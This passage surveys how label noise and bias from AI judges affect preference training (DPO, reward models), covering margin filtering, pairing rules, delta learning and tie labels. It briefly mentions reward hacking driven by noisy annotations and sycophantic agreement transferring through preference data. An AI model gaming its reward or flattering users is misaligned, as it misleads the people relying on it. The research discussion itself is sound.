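This seems to conflict with the DPO experiments by Gao's team, where noise concentrated on near-ties did as much harm as uniform noise at the same error rate. One likely reason is that Yu's method compares each attempt with several others, so a wrong result against a near-equal changes only part of the advantage, and comparisons with much better or worse attempts supply the rest. A mislabeled DPO pair has no other comparisons to correct the error. The two studies also used very different tasks and models, so this explanation is untested.

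The protection disappeared when most comparisons were near-ties. Yu added a requirement to land on the left half of the pad and had an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rank descriptions of the attempts. Before training, the judge picked the left landing over the right one 98% of the time. But early in training almost every attempt ended in a crash, and the judge ranked only 53% of nearly tied pairs of crashes correctly. In the first version, all five runs ended with a policy that always crashed. After Yu added speed and leg contact to the descriptions, the policies landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when they trained on correct comparisons.

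Here the near-ties came at the start of training because all the attempts were bad, whereas in late preference training they arise because most responses are good. In both cases, a judge's accuracy on clear pairs is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels the policy receives.

Yu also found that AI judges were more accurate when they compared attempts than when they scored them separately. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger judge, agreed with the true order on 66% of pairs when it compared two attempts and 55% when it scored each from 0 to 10, counting ties as half right. Half of the scored pairs were ties, because about half of the descriptions received a score of 0 or 9. GRPO-style training may therefore get a better signal if the judge ranks the group instead of scoring each attempt separately, though this test used descriptions of simulated landings, not ordinary text.

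### Reward models compared with DPO

Random label errors can partly cancel across pairs in both reward modeling and DPO, but the errors that remain affect the policy differently. In DPO, an arbitrary label on a near-tie directly changes the policy's probabilities for those two responses. With a reward model, the label changes the model's scores, and the policy never trains on the mislabeled pair unless it writes those responses again. If the reward model has learned broad patterns from many pairs, one wrong label has little effect on how it scores new text.

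This advantage depends on how well a single score can represent the comparisons. Yu trained reward models on the same correct comparisons that the direct method used. On LunarLander, the reward model reproduced only 70% of them, and the resulting policy scored 205, compared with 262 for the direct method. On three other control tasks, neither approach was clearly better. The direct method was not DPO. Because the comparisons contained no errors, the experiment shows that fitting a reward model can lower performance, but it doesn't test whether the reward model can average out noise.

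Fitting a reward model can also turn random label errors into consistent ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 near-ties, chance alone typically left a surplus of about 32 labels for or against an irrelevant feature. A reward model may learn a slight preference from that surplus. It then applies that preference to every response throughout reinforcement learning, so sampling more responses doesn't average it out. Group normalization can enlarge the effect when the responses' rewards are otherwise close. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) names noisy annotations as a source of reward hacking, together with neural networks' tendency to rely on superficial cues.

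An AI judge that scores each new batch directly makes different random errors each time, and these can cancel out over many steps, but a reward model's random errors stay fixed until someone retrains it on new labels.

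## Dropping low-margin pairs

If chance and bias decide most labels on near-ties, the simplest remedy is to leave those pairs out of the training data. Developers do this by dropping pairs with a low judge margin, which works against random errors that concentrate on close pairs. It works less well against bias, because bias can itself widen the margin.

### The procedure

The judge gives each response a score s, and the developer keeps the pair only if the two scores differ by more than a threshold t:

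$$|s(y_1) - s(y_2)| > t$$

Training then proceeds as usual on the remaining pairs. For example, with a threshold of 1 on a ten-point scale, the filter keeps a pair scored 8 and 6 but drops a pair scored 8 and 7.5.

Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when training Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). More recent recipes often also require the chosen response to meet a minimum standard. For safety prompts, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes sampling four responses and keeping the best and worst only if the best scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also uses both conditions, because an unsafe response can beat a much worse one by a wide margin.

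*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used much stricter rules to choose pairs for training small models that transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. A judge scored five transcriptions of each page from 0 to 1,000. If the better transcription in a pair scored at least 900, it had to lead by 200 points. If it scored between 800 and 900, it had to lead by 400. The team dropped pairs in which both transcriptions scored below 800. These rules and some other checks cut 237,260 possible pairs to 49,170.

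*CuratorKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for preparing training data, keeps a pair only if the chosen response scores above a set threshold and the rejected one scores below it. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps a pair scored 0.71 and 0.69 but drops one scored 1.0 and 0.75. Late in training, when most responses score above the threshold, this rule would drop most pairs, including some with wide margins.

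### A test with known errors

Gao and colleagues tested filtering on their artificially corrupted labels. They converted each pair's gap in gold reward into a confidence, σ(gap), and trained only on pairs above a chosen confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.8 requires a gap of about 1.4, and 0.99 requires about 4.6. They did not replace the pairs they dropped, so stricter filters left less training data.

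Filtering did not help when they had flipped labels uniformly at random, because the error rate was then the same at every threshold.

When the errors fell mostly on close pairs, filtering lowered the error rate. In the summarization data with 20% wrong Bradley-Terry labels, a pair at the 0.8 threshold had an 18% chance of a wrong label, compared with 50% for an exact tie. Training only on pairs above 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise level, even though it removed over half of the data. With a threshold of 0.99, so few pairs remained that performance fell with all types of noise.

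The filter in this test used the gold reward, which no real pipeline has. In practice, the judge that supplies the label usually supplies the margin too, so an error large enough to reverse a label can also make the wrong winner look clearly better. The test shows what a filter could achieve if the close pairs were correctly identified.

### How much the threshold matters

Tsai and colleagues filtered pairs by real judge scores. In a separate set of Llama runs, they varied the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 points on GPT-4o's 0-to-6 scale and measured the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o.

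| Minimum gap | Pairs | Win rate | Average score of rejected responses | Pairs in which GPT-4o's response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.60% | 3.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.72% | 3.39 | 30% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 38.99% | 2.01 | 38% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.38% | 1.42 | 38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.13% | 0.92 | 35% |

The model's win rate was 31.7% before training and rose at every setting. The strictest filter kept about 1% as many pairs as the loosest, fewer than 60 batches of 32, and the model trained on those pairs did no worse. But the team trained each model only once, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

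The sweep also has no run without a filter, so it cannot show whether filtering helped. Tsai and colleagues note that Rosset and colleagues, who devised the training method, had found filtering better than using all pairs.

The average score of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0 throughout, so a stricter filter mainly selected pairs with worse rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen response, and that widening the contrast helps largely because it tends to raise that quality. This may explain why the stricter filter made little difference.

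### How bias gets past the filter

A simple calculation shows what happens when a biased judge supplies both the labels and the margins. Suppose the true quality gaps in a batch and the judge's random errors in the margin both follow bell curves centered on zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier example, one response in each pair has a feature unrelated to quality, and the biased judge adds 1 to that response's lead. The true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 in the first two rows of the table and one third in the last two, because they might shrink late in training.

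| Spread of true gaps | Threshold | Unbiased judge: pairs kept | Unbiased judge: labels right | Biased judge: pairs kept | Biased judge: labels right | Biased judge: chosen response has the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100% | 75% | 100% | 68% | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 96% | 26% | 89% | 93% |
| 1/3 | none | 100% | 60% | 100% | 56% | 83% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 6% | 77% | 17% | 69% | 99% |

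When the true gaps are wide, filtering raises the biased judge's accuracy from 68% to 89%, but it also raises the share of chosen responses with the feature from 76% to 93%. Both can rise because a pair passes the filter most easily when the better response also has the feature, since quality and bias then both widen the margin. The filter removes most of the pairs in which the response without the feature won. Those pairs could have taught the policy to distinguish the feature from quality.

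When the gaps are small, nearly a third of the biased judge's labels that pass the threshold are wrong, and almost every chosen response has the feature. About three times as many pairs pass with the biased judge as with the unbiased one, so a large number of surviving pairs is not evidence of good labels. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective against random error as the gaps shrink. The unbiased judge's accuracy above the threshold falls from 96% to 77%.

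In Tsai and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's own responses won 30% of the pairs at the two loosest thresholds and 35 to 38% at the stricter ones. GPT-4o may have overrated its own writing, or its responses may really have been much better in those pairs. There was no similar sign of a bias toward longer responses, since models trained with stricter thresholds wrote shorter responses on average.

Developers can filter against a known bias. The LLM-jp-4 developers excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops pairs whose responses differ in length by more than 100 words, and pairs with equal scores. These length caps limit the effect of length but not of tone or formatting, and they also discard pairs in which the longer answer was actually better.

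### Checking labels against a second model

Another kind of filter drops a pair when a second model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports an audit of five public preference datasets in which a separate reward model scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it gave the rejected response the higher score in 20 to 30% of pairs. This was less common in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easier to recognize.

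Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's own errors, and others probably come from near-ties that either model could have judged either way. The researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each dataset with and without the disputed pairs. Dropping the pairs still raised the average score over 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Keeping only the pairs on which both judges agree does not remove a bias they share, such as a preference for flattery or a pleasant style, and the benchmarks would not reveal much about such a bias because they mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

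The filter worked less well when it was the only rule for building a new dataset from all five sources. For the Llama model, the resulting mixture scored 51.7, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. For Qwen, the scores were 57.8 and 59.6.

Filtering can also change the mix of tasks in the data. The team's first full recipe combined the reward check with requirements for prompt quality, difficulty and a high-scoring chosen response. Information-seeking prompts fell from 49% of TuluDPO to 29% of the filtered mixture, and reasoning prompts fell from 19% to 6%, while the shares of mathematics and programming rose. This first mixture scored 54.2 with Llama, barely above TuluDPO. The score rose to 56.0 after the team added back about 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code but also some information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Part of the benefit therefore came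 from rebalancing the data.

Requiring the chosen response to meet a minimum standard can also shift the data toward easy prompts. If the policy cannot yet write a good answer to a hard prompt, the filter drops every pair for that prompt, even when one answer is clearly better than another.

### Dropping pairs that are hard to learn

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed difficult pairs, measuring difficulty by model loss rather than a judge's scores. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated its loss on the other half. They averaged each pair's loss over three random splits. A pair has a high loss if models trained on other pairs tend to favor its rejected response.

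The team then trained new models on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-labeled pairs. Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9%, up from 12.5% with DPO on all the pairs, and Llama 3 8B's was 25.3%, up from 15.5%.

Wrong labels are an obvious explanation for the drop in performance, so the team reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. The test is good evidence against labels that are mostly backwards, but not against random labels on near-ties, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

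Results with models of different sizes better support the team's own explanation that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Random labels should not become more useful as a model grows, so some of the difficult pairs probably contained useful information that the smaller model could not learn.

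This method can also select for bias. If most labels in a dataset favor longer answers, models trained on it learn that preference. Pairs in which the shorter answer won then have a high loss, so the filter removes them. The team acknowledges that its method tends to produce longer responses, possibly because of bias in the data. After adjustment for length, the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 shrink from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama. Nobody has tested whether the filter itself increased the length bias.

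Other recipes also filter on the models' probabilities, but they remove different pairs. A baseline in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) drops the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) describes keeping the middle 95% of pairs and removing those at both ends, on the grounds that pairs with extreme differences in log-probability are less useful for training. The right cutoff also depends on the model. In *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), which reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already separates widely, a limit of 0.45 covered 99.9% of the pairs for Mistral, but covering the same share for Llama 3 required a limit of 0.90.

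### What close pairs can teach

The strongest argument against dropping close pairs is that they contain the distinctions a good model still has to learn. For example, two programs may differ only in how they handle an empty file, or two medical answers may differ only in whether they mention a rare drug interaction. A judge may give both responses nearly the same score, either because the difference is small or because the judge missed it. *$\xi$-DPO* treats pairs with small gaps in policy probability as informative when their rankings are reliable. However, a small judge margin is often the only sign a developer has that a ranking is unreliable.

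Cardoso and colleagues created clear pairs by deliberately keeping endlessly repetitive transcriptions as rejected responses. After DPO, the rate of such failures fell from 1.01% to 0.40% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 1.61% to 0.20% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Overall transcription scores hardly changed, going from 0.928 to 0.927 for the larger model and from 0.917 to 0.921 for the smaller one. This fits the idea that models mainly learn to avoid gross faults from wide-margin pairs, though the team did not train on close pairs for comparison. A policy late in training makes few such faults, so it may have little left to learn from the pairs that pass a strict filter.

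Developers can keep fine distinctions without relying on a judge's margin. For image-based tasks, the Llama 3 developers had a language model insert small but meaningful errors into good answers, such as a changed object or a mistake in a calculation. They used the original as the chosen response and the altered version as the rejected one. The two responses are close in wording, but the label is reliable because the developers know which one contains the error. The method is harder to apply to humor or tact, where there may be no definite error to insert.

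Filtering also removes the evidence that some responses are equally good. This may be why the translation model that Chen's team trained only on clear pairs was so overconfident about new ties. Giving close pairs less weight or labeling them as ties would preserve some of that evidence.

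## Choosing which sampled responses to pair

Besides filtering out existing pairs, developers can choose which pairs to form. The policy usually generates several responses to each prompt, and eight responses make 28 possible pairs. The usual rule pairs the response the judge scored highest with the one it scored lowest. Other rules pick a response at random or from a fixed position in the range of scores, or take one from an older version of the policy or another model.

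### What best against worst selects

Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_q, and the judge adds an independent error with standard deviation σ_e to each score. The best and worst of eight draws from a bell curve are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average, so

$$\text{observed gap} = 2.85\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{true gap} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\times \text{observed gap}$$

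The second formula holds because a response can get the top score through high quality or a scoring error in its favor, and each contributes in proportion to its share of the variance.

If judge error is as large as the quality spread, the observed gap is about 4.0 standard deviations of the judge's error and the true gap is about 2.0. If the quality spread then falls to a quarter of the judge error, as it might late in training, the observed gap is about 2.9 and the true gap about 0.17, so judge error makes up 94% of the difference in scores. This is hard to detect from the scores, because the observed gap fell by only about a quarter while the true gap fell by more than 90%.

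The table gives the true gaps for other rules, found by the same reasoning. The gaps are in standard deviations of quality, so the 0.69 for best against worst is the same gap as the 0.17 above.

| Pairing rule | True gap, error equal to quality spread | Labels right | True gap, error four times quality spread | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest two scores of eight | 0.04 | 52% | 0.02 | 50% |
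| Two random responses | 0.80 | 75% | 0.27 | 58% |
| Best of eight against a random response | 1.01 | 78% | 0.35 | 60% |
| Best against worst of eight | 2.01 | 96% | 0.69 | 69% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean score against two below | 2.83 | over 99% | 0.97 | 76% |

Pairing the response the judge scores highest with the one it scores lowest gives better labels than random pairing, even when the judge's error dominates. But the judge's bias does not cancel across prompts, as its random mistakes partly can. Suppose half of the variance in the judge's error comes from a preference for longer responses, and length is unrelated to quality. In the late case, the chosen response would be 0.7 standard deviations better in quality than the rejected one and almost 2 standard deviations longer. Drawing more samples would increase both differences.

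Kim and colleagues analyzed pairing the best of several responses with a random one, using a simplified linear model in which the true reward picks the best response. This pairing helps most when the policy is far from its target. Close to the target, the curvature of the loss, which measures how precisely the data identify the right parameters, is by their formula at most three quarters of what two random responses would give. The advantage may therefore disappear late in training even with a perfect judge. Their language-model experiment replaced the chosen responses in an existing dataset with the best of several samples. After two rounds, the resulting model beat one trained on the original data in 58.6% of comparisons, but the experiment did not compare pairing rules.

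### How bad the rejected response should be

Sampling more responses per prompt widens the score gap between the best and worst, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this soon stopped improving the trained model. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, scored by a reward model, and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

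The team then drew 200 samples per prompt and chose responses by their position in the scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one or two standard deviations above or below it. These seven positions allow 21 pairings. Pairing two standard deviations above the mean with two below gave 48.2%, about three points more than the usual rule with five samples. A smaller set of runs with 400 samples shows how much the choice of rejected response matters:

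| Position of the rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

Any rejected response between the mean and two standard deviations below it worked fairly well. This may explain why the team's other rule, which takes less compute and pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five, succeeded. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below the mean.

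It is less clear why the lowest-scoring response works badly. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but a weaker policy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They argue mathematically that a wide reward gap saturates the loss, but the DPO loss depends on the implicit margin, not on the reward model's scores. The worst of several hundred responses may have such obvious faults that the policy learns to recognize them and little else.

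Training on near-tied pairs gave poor results. The training loss hardly fell when both responses had very high scores. This could be because the labels were close to random or because the responses were too similar for the policy to tell apart, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The three-point gain is also no larger than the difference between two implementations of the baseline, which pairs the best of five responses with the worst. Meng and colleagues, whose setup the team followed, reported 48.2% for this baseline, while the team measured 45.2%.

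*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that moderate margins worked better than the widest ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different margins. Across several benchmarks, margins of 2 or 3 gave an average score 1.3 points higher than a margin of 1 and 5.4 points higher than margins of 4 or more.

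A high absolute score for the chosen response mattered more than a moderate margin. When the team kept the mix of margins the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than pairs where it scored 6 or less. When they added the rules one by one to a full recipe, requiring a moderate margin raised the average by about 0.5 points, and requiring a high score raised it by a further 1.4.

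These margins won't necessarily work in late training. He and colleagues started from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and half of the scored responses came from other models, so many of the score differences probably reflected real differences in quality. A margin of 2, like a fixed filter threshold, becomes less reliable as the quality gaps shrink.

### Why the smallest margin can work best

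In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) gave seemingly opposite advice. They wanted to make good use of a limited labeling budget, so they had to choose pairs before knowing the labels. Their policy, based on Llama 3 8B, generated eight responses to each prompt. They calculated the implicit margin of each of the 28 pairs, then selected the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. A "gold" reward model labeled the selected pair.

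Training on the pairs with the smallest margins produced the best policies, and training on those with the largest margins produced the worst, with random pairs in between. The advantage of the smallest margins also held in an evaluation by GPT-4, which had not supplied the labels. Over three rounds, policies trained on random pairs improved and then declined, while those trained on the smallest margins kept improving.

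The advice differs partly because an implicit margin measures what the policy has learned, while a judge margin estimates how much the responses differ in quality. The policy may give the same implicit reward to a correct proof and to one with a hidden mistake. That pair has zero implicit margin but a large quality gap, and the policy can learn something important from its label. In the experiment, the policy's implicit ranking agreed with the gold label on only 63% of the pairs with the largest implicit margins and 55% of those with the smallest, so its margins were a poor guide to quality.

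The other reason is that the labels are clean. A label that the policy cannot predict is useful if the policy can still learn from it, but worthless if the judge chose it at random. When the gold model defines the truth, even a pair with a tiny difference in gold reward gets the right label. With a real judge, some of the pairs whose labels the policy cannot predict will also be hard for the judge to label correctly.

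A developer could choose pairs with a small implicit margin and a large judge margin, which would favor clear differences that the policy has not yet learned. This would reduce near-ties with random labels, but it could also select for the judge's biases, because a feature that the judge overrates and the policy has not yet adopted produces the same combination of margins.

Yang and colleagues also varied how they divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds. The final policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 13.5% when most of the prompts came early, 13.1% when they were evenly spread and 12.1% when most came late. The gold model's scores were slightly higher for the even split. They attribute the benefit of early prompts to a better early policy, which writes better responses for later rounds. If real judges make more mistakes as the responses become more alike, that would be another reason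 to collect labels early, but this experiment had no such mistakes.

### Narrowing the gap on purpose

Some developers pair responses that are closer in quality as training proceeds, on the theory that a policy stops learning from differences it can already recognize. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this without a judge in *Just Say What You Want*. They asked the policy for a response worth 10 out of 10 and one worth a lower score, then used the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. In their ablation, they raised the lower score from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 7 in the third.

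After three rounds, a policy based on Mistral 7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 23.7% when the lower target stayed at 3. Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that higher targets produced better responses on average and that the gap narrowed from round to round.

This is evidence that closer pairs can help when their labels do not depend on a judge. A judge would have been a serious obstacle here, because when the team used Mistral 7B to score its own responses, it gave about 80% of them 4 out of 5. But labels from a prompt can also be wrong. The policy may write a worse answer when asked for a 10 than when asked for a 7, and the averages do not show how often this happened. The two prompts can also cause consistent differences in wording. Xu and colleagues had to remove responses with remarks such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer", because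 the policy could have used them to identify the chosen response regardless of its quality.

The team also lowered the learning rate sharply in the later rounds, which would have limited the damage from any wrong labels. They did not test the same schedule with labels from an ordinary AI judge.

### Rejecting the starting policy's responses

Wang and colleagues, who measured the ninefold narrowing described earlier, tried to preserve the gap by choosing the two responses from different pools. Each round of their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, has two phases. In the first, the current policy and the original fine-tuned model each generate seven responses to a prompt, and the current policy scores all 14. The current policy's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14, which may come from either model, becomes the rejected one.

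Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. In the second phase, this model generates seven more responses, and the current policy scores those too. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces the chosen response, while the rejected response stays the same. Training the current policy on the revised pairs then produces the policy for the next round.

Two rounds of this method take about as much computation as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for the ordinary method. Responses became somewhat longer, but most of the advantage remained after adjusting for length (27.9% against 19.9%). The advantage varied between models, with the win rate rising from 18.1% to 35.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

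Old rejected responses accounted for most of the gain. Without the future model, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 29.1%, though it needed four rounds.

The policy may not learn much from such responses. In the earlier example with rewards of 5, 4 and 2, the policy rarely wrote the worst response after one round of training. Removing that response would then raise the average reward by only 0.10, while removing the middle one would raise it by 0.22. The policy can therefore learn more from a pair of the best and middle responses, even though a pair of the best and worst is easier to label.

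The results show that old responses can still be useful, so the policy must learn more from them than to avoid those particular texts. It might learn a general direction of improvement, or only the features that distinguish recent responses from old ones. Higher scores on tests outside the training tasks suggest some real improvement. They rose from 55.0% to 56.3% on grade-school mathematics and from 23.8% to 26.2% on programming. The programming gain is about four of the test's 164 problems.

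### Learning from the difference between two models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. The first experiment showed this with a deliberately superficial feature, the number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response before training and 81 after DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three and the rejected one had two. Supervised fine-tuning on the responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4.

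The policy had moved in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, and ended up far beyond both. Old responses could teach a policy in the same way, but the experiment also shows that a small, consistent difference in style can shift a policy a long way.

The effects were smaller with ordinary responses. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

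Geng and colleagues then used this idea to replace the judge in a full training recipe. They paired responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on these pairs scored 63.4 on average, up from 57.2. Training on the original data, in which stronger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them, gave 63.0. GPT-4o's labels differed from about a fifth of the size-based labels, but training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave 62.9, no overall improvement.

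The quality gap still mattered. The team tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score their responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before training. Both responses in these pairs were much better than what the policy could write, and training made both less likely.

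The team's theory, for a simple classifier instead of a language model, gives a condition under which the difference between two teachers helps a student:

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,s$$

α_c, α_r and α_0 measure how closely the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student match the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. The term s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. The useful signal on the left shrinks as the teachers become more alike and as the student improves. If α_0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the second factor falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

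If the errors are unrelated, s is usually close to zero in a model with many parameters. That assumption is less plausible in iterative training, where the two teachers may be versions of the student and share its mistakes.

*Olmo 3* combined delta learning with an AI judge. After using stronger models to write responses had failed to improve the data, the developers rebuilt the GPT-judged pairs to have larger quality gaps, and the new pairs clearly outperformed the older dataset. They then added pairs labeled by the delta-learning rule. The two kinds of data improved different abilities, and combining them worked best. Both had a length bias before filtering. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was longer by at least 538 tokens (pieces of words) in the judged data and 564 in the delta-learning data, so the bias was present even without the judge.

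Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the larger model has a certain feature in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller model in a share p_r. If every pair uses the same two models, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the smaller one in 40%, bullet points predict the label 70% of the time. This holds even if the larger model's response is always better, so a pairing rule can introduce a systematic bias even when the labels are correct. Adding more prompts does not remove this bias. It also remains if the larger model uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in essays, because the policy can learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

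In their experiments, data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, improved all six policies on average. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B responses to the same prompts made half of the policies worse and helped the others little or not at all. For a seventh policy, OLMo 2 1B, the original data from many models raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

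This conflicts with the earlier success of delta learning, and the reason is not yet clear. Most of the new policies were smaller, and the training used a length-adjusted form of DPO. The comparison also changed the number of response writers and the labeling method. When Curci and colleagues added more writers but kept the size-based labels, most policies recovered part of the loss, which supports their explanation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a tendency to agree with the user passes to the trained model through pairs unrelated to agreement.

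The *AIR* experiments suggest that using another model's responses is less risky when the judge's scores, rather than the source, decide which response is chosen. *AIR* paired each of the policy's responses with one from a different model and let the judge's scores decide which was better. This beat pairs from other models alone by 1.4 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.6. Always choosing the policy's response lowered the average over three benchmarks from 29.4 to 23.4, and always rejecting it lowered the average to 15.9. All three datasets contained equal numbers of responses from the policy and from other models, but only the first allowed either source to supply the chosen response.

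## Labeling pairs as ties

Dropping close pairs leaves the policy with no examples of responses that are equally good. Developers can instead keep these pairs and label them as ties. This requires a judge that can report a tie and a loss function that can use tie labels.

### How a judge reports a tie

The simplest way to label ties is to offer the judge a third answer. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) uses a judge prompt that allows a verdict of A, B or tie, although it uses the prompt to evaluate trained models, not to label training data. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked two open models a yes-or-no question about whether the two responses were equally good. On the same dataset of over 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B found 847 ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 72B found 3,553 (about 2.2%).

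Both counts are probably too low. In one pair from this dataset, a user wants help planning a running routine. One response asks "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models gave the two nearly identical scores on average. People also use the tie option much more often. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports ties in 29.4% of a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. This is only a rough comparison because the pairs are different, but it fits the earlier finding that an AI judge picked a winner in 43% of the pairs that people agreed were ties.

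Equal scores are a second source of ties. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave both responses the same overall score in 17.0% of about 383,000 pairs. In one such pair, about the dancer Ninette de Valois, the responses give the same facts in a different order. But the overall score combines helpfulness, honesty and other qualities, so two responses can also tie when one is more helpful and the other is more honest. The number of ties also depends on the scale. Mistral 7B gave about 80% of its own responses a score of 4 out of 5, so at least 64% of randomly drawn pairs would have tied.

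A developer can also show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict reverses, which also measures the judge's confidence. If the judge chooses at random between equally good responses, this method finds only half of the exact ties, because two random choices agree half the time. Position bias causes the opposite error by turning clear pairs into ties. When the quality gap is 2 in log-odds, an unbiased Bradley-Terry judge reverses its verdict on 21% of pairs. If appearing first adds 2 to a response's log-odds of winning, the judge reverses its verdict on 50%.

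### Two models with room for a tie

The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie no probability, so statisticians extended it. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, starts from the limits of perception. A judge perceives the reward gap d plus some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived lead exceeds a threshold α. With ν = e^α, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

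When ν = 1, the threshold α is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3, which makes α about 1.1 and gives two equally good responses a 50% probability of a tie.

Davidson's version, from 1970, starts from a rule about odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing equals e^d, and Davidson wanted to keep that property. The Rao-Kupper model breaks it. At a gap of 1 its ratio of wins to losses is 4.4, not 2.7. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing:

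$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

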